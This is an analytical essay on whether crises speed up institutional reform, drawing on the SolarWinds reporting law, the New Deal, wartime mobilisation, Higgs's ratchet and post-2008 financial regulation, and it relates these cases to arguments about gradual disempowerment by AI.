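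Covid-19 dominated politics even though it met few of the criteria. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic was rare and harmful but not sudden, since American officials had weeks of warning. It struck the whole world instead of one community, and public health officials knew of it before the public did. Yet in their counts since 1995, Covid-19 increased mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* far more than SARS, Ebola or swine flu did. The estimates cover only nine months of the pandemic, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Congress also passed eleven Covid-related laws between March and August 2020.

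A problem can open a policy window without a sudden event like an earthquake, which in one respect supports the argument that crises can speed up institutional change. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that indicators can have the same effect as a focusing event if they worsen quickly enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Those counts rose over months, whereas the indicators of gradual disempowerment might take decades to worsen.

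### From the SolarWinds breach to a reporting law

In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to software from SolarWinds, which many large organisations used to manage their networks. Thousands of customers, including several US federal agencies, had installed the update. The American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm FireEye had discovered the breach while investigating an intrusion into its own systems and chose to disclose it, though no general law required it to tell the government.

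A proposal to change this already existed. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to devise a national cyber defence strategy, had published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. Four of the commission's members sat in Congress, so the proposal had advocates there. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

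The fifteen months between the breach and the law complicate what looks like a clear illustration of Kingdon's model. During 2021, members of Congress introduced competing bills with different deadlines. In May of that year, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. Even so, in December negotiators left incident reporting out of the annual defence bill, and a reporting requirement seemed unlikely to pass. Then Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials warned of Russian cyberattacks, and within three weeks the requirement became law as part of a large spending bill. The breach did not produce the law alone, so the sequence fits O'Donovan's finding about repeated experience better than it fits the idea of a single shock.

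According to a blog post by gabsherm, the law drew heavily on the Commission's recommendations, about 80% of which officials carried out over the following five years. The post does not compare the texts, and the 80% measures the Commission's success in general, so it is weak evidence of where this one law came from. The Commission had supplied the main principle, that operators of critical infrastructure should have a duty to report incidents to the federal government. The precise deadlines came out of the bargaining in 2021, and Congress left many other details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which receives the reports. The Act gave the agency up to three and a half years to write the rules that would make the duty binding.

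The 80% is also weak evidence for the power of crises. On 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds breach became public, Congress passed a defence bill that contained some two dozen of the Commission's recommendations. Three weeks later, it overrode President Trump's veto of the bill. Those proposals advanced because they were well prepared and had supporters in Congress, and because a defence bill passes every year. The crises seem to have created a majority for imposing the kind of duty that businesses tend to resist.

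### Punctuations, junctures and windows

The three notions are easy to confuse because a famous reform can be an instance of all of them. They describe different things, and an observer can recognise them at different times:

| | What the word describes | Earliest time to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | An outcome, namely a policy change much larger than usual | Once the new law or budget is public |
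| Critical juncture | A period of openness in which choices have lasting effects | The openness at the time, the lasting effects years or decades later |
| Policy window | A short chance to pass a proposal | While it is open, though with much guesswork |

Relief spending after a hurricane can be a punctuation without being a critical juncture or a policy window. It may multiply within a year, which would stand out in any budget data, and then fall back. Existing programmes pay out under existing rules, so nobody needs an opening to win support for a new idea, and institutions are unchanged afterwards.

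Bill Clinton's attempt to guarantee health insurance for all Americans was a policy window that did not lead to a punctuation. The problem was familiar and the new president wanted to act, but supporters of reform could not unite behind one plan, and the effort died in Congress in 1994. It is also hard to call the period a critical juncture, because the failure did not settle the question. Barack Obama had another chance in 2009, and Congress passed a different plan the following year.

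The European democracies that survived the 1930s show that a critical juncture can occur without a policy window. In some of them, much depended on whether conservative parties allied with extremists or helped defend the constitution. Their choices had large and lasting consequences, even though the form of government did not change. Kingdon's model does not describe these choices well, because they were decisions about alliances rather than chances to enact a proposal that was already prepared.

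Capoccia and Kelemen do not count tipping points as critical junctures. At a tipping point, a slow cause has accumulated until it passes a threshold, as in the invented country that let a gap grow for eight years and then closed it. The change may be abrupt, but the pressure towards it grew steadily, and there was no brief period in which decisions mattered far more than at other times. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has this form. If it is a slow cumulative process, people who wait for the decisive moment may wait for one that never comes, while decisions about tax, policing or automated benefits matter about as much in one year as in the next.

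### What severity cannot supply

Chatham House's 2026 report compared three crises, and the most severe did not lead to the most institutional change. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but Chatham House finds that it left few or no lasting international mechanisms for dealing with similar threats. The comparison is loose, because it sets a national reform beside an international failure, and WannaCry did not lead to much international cooperation either. Still, Chatham House's explanation agrees with Birkland's work on disasters. Britain already had an agency with the necessary expertise, whereas the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers and governments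 were blaming one another. On this account, crises speed up the use of existing channels but rarely create new ones.

A more severe crisis may help reform less than better preparation does. Suppose, for illustration, that after a grave event there is a 90% chance that officials recognise the underlying problem, a 50% chance that somebody has a workable proposal, and a 40% chance that the government wants to act. If these are independent, all three hold in 18% of cases. An event severe enough to make recognition certain raises this only to 20%. If advocates have instead prepared well enough to make a workable proposal 90% likely, the figure is 32%.

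The independence assumption is unrealistic and understates the effect of severity. A frightening event can also change the national mood, silence opponents and let ministers bypass the veto points that help hold policy in place. If it doubles the chance of a willing government to 80%, reform follows in 36% of cases without extra preparation and in 65% with the better preparation. But a crisis doesn't supply a ready proposal, and officials who start drafting when it strikes have to work at great speed. The bank-rescue plan that became law in 2008 had existed in outline before the panic.

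Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that severity alone reliably sets off reform. A narrower version is plausible, in which a severe problem tends to set off a burst of change when officials recognise it as a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the government is willing to act. Advocates worried about AI can work on the proposals now, but they have less control over the other two conditions. Officials might never recognise a gradual loss of influence as a single problem that needs a response, and a government that depended less on its citizens would have less reason to act.

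## The New Deal and wartime mobilization

People who argue that crises speed up institutions usually start with the United States between 1933 and 1945. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and regulation during the Great Depression, gave Americans public pensions, unemployment insurance and protection for their bank deposits. A few years later his administration took control of much of the economy to fight the Second World War. Both episodes are good evidence for premise 1, that institutions change in bursts. The evidence for premise 3, that the reforms fit the problem and last, is mixed, and both episodes depended on conditions that a crisis does not always bring.

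### Three years of slump before the burst

The New Deal began in March 1933, more than three years after the American stock market crashed in October 1929. By November 1932 unemployment had passed 20% and annual output was nearly 28% below its 1929 peak, according to *What Was New About the New Deal?* (Fishback and Wallis, 2012).

President Herbert Hoover and Congress nearly doubled federal spending, according to Fishback (2014) in *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*. Fishback and Wallis put the rise between 1929 and 1932 at 88% after inflation, which was faster than in Roosevelt's first three years, though from a lower base. Hoover also created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender to banks and railways, and in 1932 he let it lend $300 million to cities for poor relief, which Americans had long regarded as a matter for states and towns.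 But he mostly put more money through existing programmes. Changes to the rules on who supervised banks or supported the unemployed largely had to wait for Roosevelt.

The wait hurt bank depositors. Between 1930 and 1932 an average of 1,699 banks a year suspended business (Silber 2009, *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*). In February 1933 Michigan's governor closed every bank in his state to keep one in Detroit from failing. Depositors elsewhere took this as proof that no bank was safe. In four weeks the cash people held rose by more than 30%, and by 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

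The Constitution made matters worse by keeping Roosevelt, who won the election in November 1932, out of office until March. Hoover refused to act on the banks unless Roosevelt publicly endorsed the measures, and Roosevelt replied that he had no authority yet (Financial History, 2023). In January 1933 the states ratified an amendment that shortened this gap, but it came too late to help. The worst weeks of the crisis therefore fell when neither man would act, which shows that pressure can peak without producing a decision.

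### A banking law in one day

The federal government moved quickly once Roosevelt took office. On Sunday 5 March, his first full day, he proclaimed a "bank holiday" that closed every bank in the country from the next morning. On Thursday 9 March, Congress received the Emergency Banking bill and passed it the same evening. According to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, many members had no opportunity to read it.

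Congress could pass the bill in a day because others had spent longer preparing it. Greene credits Hoover's Treasury staff with that work. Hoover's Treasury Secretary, Ogden Mills, stayed on at his successor's request to help with the drafting, and Financial History reports that his economic team stayed with him. They had older laws to draw on. The clause on emergency currency followed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908, which the Treasury had used to stop a panic in 1914. Roosevelt had based the bank holiday on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute.

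On 12 March Roosevelt told radio listeners that only sound banks would reopen. Nobody could have examined thousands of banks in a week, and Silber argues that the real reassurance came from an unofficial guarantee of all deposits. The Act allowed the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which together form the American central bank, to issue notes against a commercial bank's ordinary assets without gold backing. A reopened bank could therefore get as much cash as its customers asked for, provided the Reserve Banks were willing to lend. The Reserve Banks feared losses, so Roosevelt promised by telegram to ask Congress to cover any.

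By the end of March the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn during the panic. A week of rapid action had stopped the runs, though some economists credit the wider recovery more to the dollar's later break with gold. The action could not undo three years of bank failures, and in mid-April 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

### Old ideas and a few new ones

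In the three months after the banking law, a period later known as the Hundred Days, Congress passed laws on relief, farming, industry, mortgages and banks. In a second wave of laws in 1935, it created a national pension system, supported unemployment insurance and gave workers an enforceable right to bargain through a union.

Raymond Moley, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, later described the New Deal as a loose collection of ideas, "some new, most borrowed from the past". Fishback and Wallis checked this claim for each programme, and the table below follows their account of the programmes' earlier versions.

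| New Deal measure | Earlier version | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance of bank deposits (1933) | State schemes, most of them costly failures | Still in force |
| Industrial codes on prices and wages (1933) | Proposals that trade associations had pressed since the early 1920s | The Supreme Court ended them in 1935 |
| Payments to farmers for growing less (1933) | Minimal experiments under Hoover | Congress rebuilt the scheme after a defeat in court, and versions of it survive |
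| Federal purchase of troubled mortgages (1933) | None | Ended as planned, in 1951 |
| Emergency work relief (1933 and 1935) | Local poor relief since colonial times | Ended by the close of 1942 |
| Grants for the elderly poor, the blind and poor children (1935) | Schemes in 28, 28 and 46 of the 48 states | Lasted for decades until other programmes replaced them |
| Unemployment insurance (1935) | Wisconsin's scheme, which had not yet paid anyone | Still in force |
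| National old-age pensions (1935) | A loose precedent in pensions for Civil War veterans | Still in force |

Wisconsin passed its unemployment insurance law in 1932 but was still building up a reserve in 1935. Reformers could cite the law as proof that a legislature would accept one, but they had no evidence yet that the scheme worked. They did have people who knew how to design one, including Edwin Witte, a Wisconsin economist who directed the staff of the committee that prepared the federal bill.

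The federal government then spread the idea by levying a 3% payroll tax and reserving 90% of the proceeds for state unemployment funds, which a state could draw on only if it set up a scheme. By 1939 every state had approved one. Relief had spread even faster. In 1932 only seven states had a relief agency and had spent money on the unemployed, but by the end of 1933, after federal grants began, all 48 had. This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, since dozens of legislatures that had done little for years changed course within months.

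The proposals that were ready in advance were not always good ones. Trade associations had long asked the government to protect them from price competition, and in June 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act gave them much of what they wanted. Each industry wrote a code that set minimum prices, wages and working hours. Once approved, the code bound every firm in the industry, including firms that had no part in writing it. Most industries had a code within a year. Large firms wrote many of the codes, and small firms complained about them. Microeconomists who have studied the codes describe them as government-enforced cartels.

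It is less clear whether the codes harmed the recovery. Some economists' simulations suggest that the codes and related labour policies slowed it substantially. Other studies find that a package of policies including the codes helped the recovery by convincing people that prices would stop falling, but they do not isolate the codes' effect. In May 1935, in a case involving the Schechter family's poultry business, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given the president too much lawmaking power and had reached too far into local commerce. The ruling ended the New Deal's most sweeping attempt to reorganise the economy after less than two years. Few people wanted the codes back, and the administration did not revive them.

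Other measures did more good. Fishback and Wallis summarise statistical studies in which each additional $2 million or so of relief spending was associated with one fewer infant death, one fewer suicide and 2.4 fewer deaths from infectious disease. Federal mortgage purchases kept home ownership in smaller counties at about 40% in 1940; without them, it would probably have fallen to 37%. *How Successful Was the New Deal?* (Fishback 2016) reports that farm programmes typically helped large landowners, while sharecroppers, tenants and labourers lost opportunities because owners who were paid to plant less needed fewer of them.

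Many states banned banks from opening branches, a well-known cause of bank failures because it tied each bank to the fortunes of a single town. Fishback and Wallis find that the New Deal's banking laws did little to change this. Congress insured deposits instead, although state insurance schemes had mostly collapsed and Roosevelt opposed the idea. Bank suspensions fell to an average of 45 a year between 1934 and 1940, but part of that fall must be because the weakest banks had disappeared in 1933. The savings and loan failures of the 1980s revived doubts about deposit insurance.

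### Why some of the New Deal lasted

Fishback and Wallis explain what survived more by who controlled the money than by results. Harry Hopkins, who ran emergency relief for Roosevelt, had great freedom to decide how much each state received. He used this freedom to press governors to spend more of their states' own money, and seven times he took over a state's relief administration. After Hopkins accused the governor of Ohio of using relief for political purposes, the governor swore out a warrant for Hopkins's arrest.

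When the administration proposed a permanent system in 1935, it wanted a national administrator with similar discretion, but that provision failed in the first House committee hearings. Congress instead set the terms on which the federal government would match state spending, up to a limit per person, and forbade the new Social Security Board to withhold grants over a state's choice of staff. Fishback and Wallis find that spending programmes across the New Deal either acquired rules that limited federal officials' discretion or disappeared. These rules helped reforms last but did not make them better suited to their purpose, and some welfare professionals feared that state control would bring back patronage.

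The pension system also lasted because workers paid for it through a tax on their wages. Roosevelt later told an adviser that these contributions would give them a claim that no politician could easily cancel. But the system reached people slowly. The first monthly pensions went out in 1940, and much of the protection came only with the expansion of 1950. This is encouraging for premise 3, because a modest reform can grow after the emergency has passed, but that growth requires a public that can still press for more.

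### From 255 aircraft a month to 9,000

Wartime mobilisation also began after a delay. Germany was openly rearming by 1935 and invaded Poland in September 1939, but the United States remained neutral. The German conquest of most of western Europe by June 1940 changed American policy. According to the local history site Albion Alumni, which relies on the military historian I. B. Holley, Congress and the president then authorised a programme of 50,000 aircraft, which required four times the existing factory capacity. This was a year and a half before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the country into the war, so fear of a future attack was enough to start mobilisation.

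The table shows federal spending, from FRED's *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product*, and the number of military aircraft the armed forces accepted from factories, from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*. The aircraft figures include American-financed production in Canada.

| Year | Federal spending, % of GDP | Military aircraft accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9.2 | 6,028 |
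| 1941 | 10.6 | 19,445 |
| 1942 | 21.2 | 47,675 |
| 1943 | 38.7 | 85,433 |
| 1944 | 40.7 | 95,272 |
| 1945 | 40.7 | 45,377 (to August) |
| 1946 | 24.3 | – |
| 1947 | 13.8 | – |
| 1948 | 10.8 | – |

The fiscal year then ran from July to June, but FRED divides each fiscal year's spending by the calendar year's GDP. The government's *Historical Tables* use GDP for the same fiscal year and show a slightly higher peak of 42.7% in 1944.

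Monthly US aircraft output rose from 255 in January 1940 to 2,128 in November 1941, the last full month before Pearl Harbor, and peaked at 9,086 in March 1944. These counts understate the change because almost half of the aircraft built in 1940 were trainers and only 61 were heavy bombers, whereas factories delivered 15,173 heavy bombers in 1944. Employment in the industry grew from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). Hiring alone does not explain the growth in output, since the airframe weight produced per employee rose more than fourfold between January 1941 and May 1944.

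Even in total war, some things took years. Ford began building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in 1941, and the plant delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. *Aircraft and Equipment* notes that some items had a production cycle of up to two years. Washington could not remove that wait by issuing an order, just as a vote could not supply the AI Act's missing standards and certifiers.

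### Controls on production, prices and pay

Roosevelt went through several coordinating bodies before he found one with enough authority. A month after Pearl Harbor he created the War Production Board, which Webb, in Warfare History Network, describes as having sweeping powers. Under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, it decided which industries received scarce materials and which civilian goods factories had to stop making. Carmakers had been reluctant to give up a booming market in 1941, when they built more than three million cars. The Board ordered them to stop, and the last civilian cars were built in February 1942.

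Much of this had precedents. A War Industries Board had tried to direct production in the First World War, and army officers had drafted mobilisation plans between the wars. Roosevelt did not adopt those plans as they stood, and the first methods often failed. In 1942 officials granted priority to more orders than the available steel and copper could fill, which made the priority ratings nearly worthless. The War Production Board then switched to allocating fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium to each military programme, which took until 1943. Finding arrangements that worked therefore took a year or more of expensive correction, during which monthly output figures made mistakes obvious.

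Price control followed a similar course. Congress gave the Office of Price Administration legal powers in January 1942, and in April the agency froze most retail prices at their highest March level. It later added rationing and tighter rules for food. Official consumer prices rose by about 2% a year in 1944 and 1945, but the true increase was larger because of black markets and declining quality of goods.

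Before the war, only about four million Americans owed income tax, and they paid it the year after they earned the money. Congress extended the tax to tens of millions of wage earners, many of whom would not have saved enough to pay a year later. From July 1943, employers therefore withheld the tax from each paycheck. They already knew how to do this because they had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937, so a pension reform from the Depression made it easier to raise taxes during the war.

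Speed did not always serve the public. Ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, around two-thirds of them American citizens. The army had no evidence of disloyalty against them as individuals, but the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944.

### What was left by 1947

Americans dismantled most of the war economy quickly. The War Production Board closed in November 1945. Congress let price control lapse in the summer of 1946 and revived it in a weaker form, but the government had abandoned most of it by November. Prices then rose, averaging about 14% more in 1947 than in 1946. The armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and the law that authorised conscription expired that March, though Congress brought the draft back in 1948.

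About 95% of the increase in spending as a share of GDP between 1940 and 1944 had disappeared by 1948. More of the tax increase lasted. According to the budget office's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, federal receipts averaged about 5% of GDP in the 1930s, peaked at 20.5% in 1944 and were 14.2% in 1950. Only about two-fifths of the rise had been reversed by then, and receipts remained mostly between 15% and 20% of GDP for nearly sixty years.

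Manufacturers wanted to sell cars again and voters were tired of rationing, so the controls had few defenders after the surrender. Tax withholding faced no such opposition, and the government needed it to pay interest on the war debt and, soon, to pay for the Cold War. The part of the mobilisation that lasted best was the one most useful to the state, not the one that best met the original emergency.

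### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs turned observations like these into a theory in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He describes a ratchet in which state powers grow during a crisis and then shrink only part of the way back, so each emergency starts from a higher level than the last.

Higgs argues that public opinion, courts and reluctance to pay taxes limit what governments do in ordinary times. In an emergency people demand action, and officials often prefer commands to spending because commands hide their cost. A government that drafts soldiers, for example, does not have to offer wages high enough to attract volunteers. When the emergency ends, the new agencies have staff and clients who defend them, courts have approved powers they would once have refused, and citizens have grown used to both. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Government Growth*, Higgs emphasises that wartime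 powers become embedded in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. He cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

The New Deal fits this account well in one respect, because many of its tools came from the First World War. The statute behind the bank holiday dated from 1917, and Hoover had modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation on the War Finance Corporation of 1918. Roosevelt then used the corporation to fund one new programme after another without asking Congress for money each time. If crises leave such tools behind, governments may respond faster to the next one. But the tools suit the kind of crisis that produced them, and no earlier emergency has left governments with laws for an economy that no longer needs most people's work.

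The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain much of the growth of government. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments relative to its economy in the developed world. Many Western governments were also expanding before the First World War, and government grew significantly in the 1970s without a world war.

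American figures partly support him. Fishback and Wallis calculate that spending by all levels of government nearly doubled relative to GDP between 1902 and 1927, from 7% to 12%, and rose to 20% by 1940, which was not a faster rate of growth. But in the 1930s spending shifted from local to federal government. The local share fell from 57% to 38%, while the federal share rose from 30% to 45%. The modern headcount is also ambiguous. According to the Independent Institute, which published a 2025 symposium on the ratchet, federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. That was slower than population growth, while state and local government grew much more.

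Higgs has replied that such tests measure the wrong thing. In a passage reproduced on the blog Liberty and Responsibility (2013), he argues that a study of government growth must include the government's scope and power, for which there is no convenient series of numbers. This is a fair point about the New Deal, since a law that requires employers to bargain with unions adds almost nothing to the budget. It also makes his theory harder to refute, because one can nearly always find a power that outlasted the crisis. The evidence from the 1940s suggests a limited version of the theory, in which crises left lasting changes in taxation and legal authority but spending mostly fell back. The higher spending of the 1950s owed much to the Korean War and the Cold War, and it is hard to tell how much of it the Second World War had made possible.

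The ratchet supports the claim in premise 3 of the reply from crises that reforms last. But it gives no reason to expect the lasting reforms to be the ones that protect people, since it applies to emergency powers over citizens at least as well as to pensions.

### Workers, soldiers, voters and idle factories

Both responses were fast partly because nearly everyone could see the harm or threat. Millions saw the queues outside their own banks, and newspapers reported the fall of Paris within hours. Officials therefore spent little time in 1933 or 1940 persuading the public that a problem existed, though they argued a lot about what to do.

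The government also depended on the people it was asking to endure the crisis. In 1932, veterans of the First World War camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus Congress had promised them for the 1940s. Hoover and Congress refused, and the army's violent clearance of the camp damaged Hoover's re-election campaign. The veterans kept lobbying, and in January 1936, an election year, Congress voted them the money over Roosevelt's veto. About 3.3 million veterans applied, for a total of $3.2 billion.

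The state depended on people even more during the war, when it needed two million aircraft workers, 12 million people in uniform and some 40 million taxpayers. Union leaders promised not to strike, and in return the government adopted rules that helped unions keep their members. In 1944 Congress offered returning soldiers money for education and cheap loans for houses, partly because it remembered the bonus march. In these two cases, the state's need for people was a large part of why institutions responded. Whether a state that ran largely on AI would still need people in this way is a separate question.

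Both governments could also draw on idle workers and factories. In late 1933 the Civil Works Administration put 3.6 million people to work within about six weeks, which it could not have done if they had already had jobs. In 1940 roughly one worker in seven was still unemployed by the usual count, and many factories had room to produce more. At first, the country could make weapons without giving up much else, and hard choices, such as ending car production, came later. Higgs has questioned how well civilians really lived during the war, but the initial slack is not in dispute. It meant that fewer people stood to lose from fast action, which reduced resistance.

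This limits how far the bursts support premise 1. They show what American institutions could do when the public was alarmed, the state needed its citizens and resources stood idle. They are weaker evidence of what those institutions could do if any of these conditions were missing. For example, a law that kept people in jobs that machines did more cheaply would require firms and consumers to give up a gain they already enjoyed. That is closer to stopping car production in 1941, which the carmakers resisted, than to hiring the unemployed in 1933.

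The New Deal also affects premise 3, because it protected people unevenly, and those with little influence tended to get less. Sharecroppers and farm labourers in the South lost work under the farm programme, and poll taxes and literacy tests kept many of them, especially Black Southerners, from voting. The 1935 pension law and the 1938 minimum wage law both left out farm and domestic workers. Historians disagree about how much the pension exclusion was due to Southern legislators and how much to the difficulty of collecting payroll taxes from farms and private households. If people had already lost their influence when a crisis over AI arrived, they might likewise get little protection, even if institutions changed quickly.

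## Financial reform after 2008 and the Covid-19 emergency measures

In the banking panic of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had tools that Roosevelt lacked, including deposit insurance, tax records on nearly every worker and agencies for most kinds of emergency, so these cases are a better guide to what institutions can do today. As with the New Deal, the main questions are how long governments waited, how fast they moved once they started, where their measures came from and how many lasted. In both crises governments spent money and used emergency powers within weeks but took years to make permanent rules, and they later loosened or dropped much of what they had done.

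### A rescue plan written before the panic

American house prices began to fall in 2006, and in August 2007 investors stopped lending against securities built from risky mortgages. The Treasury first encouraged the largest banks to set up a joint fund to buy these securities. The fund never started because the banks disagreed about prices and worried that it was too complicated, as former officials recall in a draft history from Brookings (2018).

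In February 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve. Two advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a plan called "Break the Glass", after the case around a fire alarm. In April Paulson took them to present it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. The plan listed four things the government could do if the financial system collapsed: buy mortgage securities from banks, insure them, refinance homeowners' loans, or put capital into the banks in return for shares. A programme of that size needed money from Congress, but Paulson did not ask for it in the spring because he expected members to refuse until the danger was obvious.

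The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the insurer AIG survived only because the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the next day. In his first-hand account of the crisis, Swagel (2009) describes how investors then pulled their savings out of money market funds, which froze the market where companies borrow for everyday expenses. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill that asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets and would have barred the courts from reviewing how the Treasury spent it. gabsherm describes the bill as months old, but this seems to merge two documents. The idea of buying assets came from the April plan, and the bill was written in the week of the panic.

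The House of Representatives rejected an expanded bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, although President George W. Bush and the leaders of both parties supported it. Share prices fell by nearly 9% that day. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 votes to 171. Bush signed it that afternoon, 18 days after Lehman's failure. Even at the height of a financial crisis, a prepared plan failed at first. Members changed their minds partly because markets reacted to their vote within minutes, and lawmakers rarely get such quick feedback on policy mistakes.

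Eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury changed its approach and announced that it would put $250 billion of capital directly into banks. It was using what Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) calls the "extraordinary discretion" that Congress had granted it. This was the fourth option in the April plan. Buying assets would have required the Treasury to price thousands of complicated securities while banks were failing. The Treasury eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, as a companion chapter from Brookings (2018) reports. Its wide discretion also made its decisions hard for outsiders to follow. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), created to watch over the money, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

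The rescue stopped the panic, and because most banks repaid the money, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the programme's final cost at around $31 billion. Help for homeowners came more slowly. According to Swagel, the foreclosure-prevention plan that the Obama administration introduced in March 2009 refined one that the Treasury had developed in October 2007. That was a wait of seventeen months between draft and use, compared with six for the bank plan. Both plans were ready, so readiness does not explain the difference. A large bank's failure threatened the whole financial system within days, while foreclosures did their damage one household at a time.

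### Twenty-two months to a law and years to its rules

Permanent reform began with a Treasury proposal in June 2009. The House passed a bill that December and the Senate passed its own in May 2010. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure.

Much of the Dodd-Frank Act's content was also older than the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect borrowers in 2007, and the Act created one, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 1998 Brooksley Born, the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had suggested regulating the private trade in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event. Congress stopped her, and in 2000 it exempted most of that trade from regulation. Dodd-Frank brought it under supervision. The Act's procedure for winding up a large failing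 financial firm resembled the one that the deposit insurer already used for ordinary banks. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against a more radical idea, a size limit that would have broken up the biggest banks.

Congress left the details to regulators, who had to write about 400 rules, most of them by a fixed date. They soon fell behind. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) projected that they would have missed 131 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary. The table shows the running count kept by the law firm Davis Polk. The figures for the end of 2011 come from ThinkAdvisor (2012), and those for later years come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

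| Date | Deadlines that had passed | Of these, still without a final rule | Final rules, out of all those required |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 149 (74.5%) | – |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 (61.6%) | 158 of 398 |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 (45.4%) | 208 of 398 |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 (22.5%) | 274 of 390 |

The third column shrinks as regulators finish overdue rules, so it understates how many deadlines they had missed. It also gives the same weight to a minor reporting form as to the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading with their own money and required five agencies to agree. Some regulators were much faster than others. By July 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had finished 42 of 95, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). The SEC did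 not adopt its rule on recovering executive bonuses based on faulty accounts until October 2022.

Several things slowed the regulators down. They had to publish drafts and answer comments, most of which came from the firms they were about to regulate. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that gave shareholders more say in choosing directors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not analysed the rule's costs properly. Other regulators then took longer over their own analysis. Some of the delay was useful, because rules written in a panic may not suit the problem. But the panic had also produced the public anger that got the Act through Congress, and by 2013 most voters had stopped paying attention, while the banks' lawyers were still following the rule-making.

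### Bank capital from Basel to Washington

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Many banks had too little of it in 2008. In September 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, agreed on new minimum standards known as Basel III. These raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5%. Two years was fast for an agreement among more than two dozen jurisdictions. The G20 group of large economies had moved faster, creating the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 to coordinate financial rules worldwide.

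Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House's comparison of three crises, attribute much of this speed to institutions that already existed. The Financial Stability Board replaced a similar forum, and central banks and finance ministries had worked together for decades. The same institutions gave poorer countries little say, though the crisis had harmed those countries too. One part of the new system could work without another crisis. Regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank whose score passes a threshold must automatically hold more capital.

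Basel standards are not binding until each country writes them into its own rules, and the last part of the standards has been the hardest to adopt in the United States. In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on stricter ways for banks to calculate how risky their assets are. American regulators did not propose them until July 2023. Their version would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19%, according to Roland (2026), *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. Critics argued that it would make loans more expensive and put American banks at a disadvantage abroad, while supporters thought it crucial for financial stability, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and regulators never finalised it.

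In March 2026 regulators proposed a replacement that would lower the largest banks' requirements by 4.8%. The reason given in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) was that almost two decades of experience had shown that some elements of the post-crisis system "may warrant recalibration". Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote within the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). In the United States, the Basel III programme, which began as a tightening after 2008, will therefore probably end with a modest loosening.

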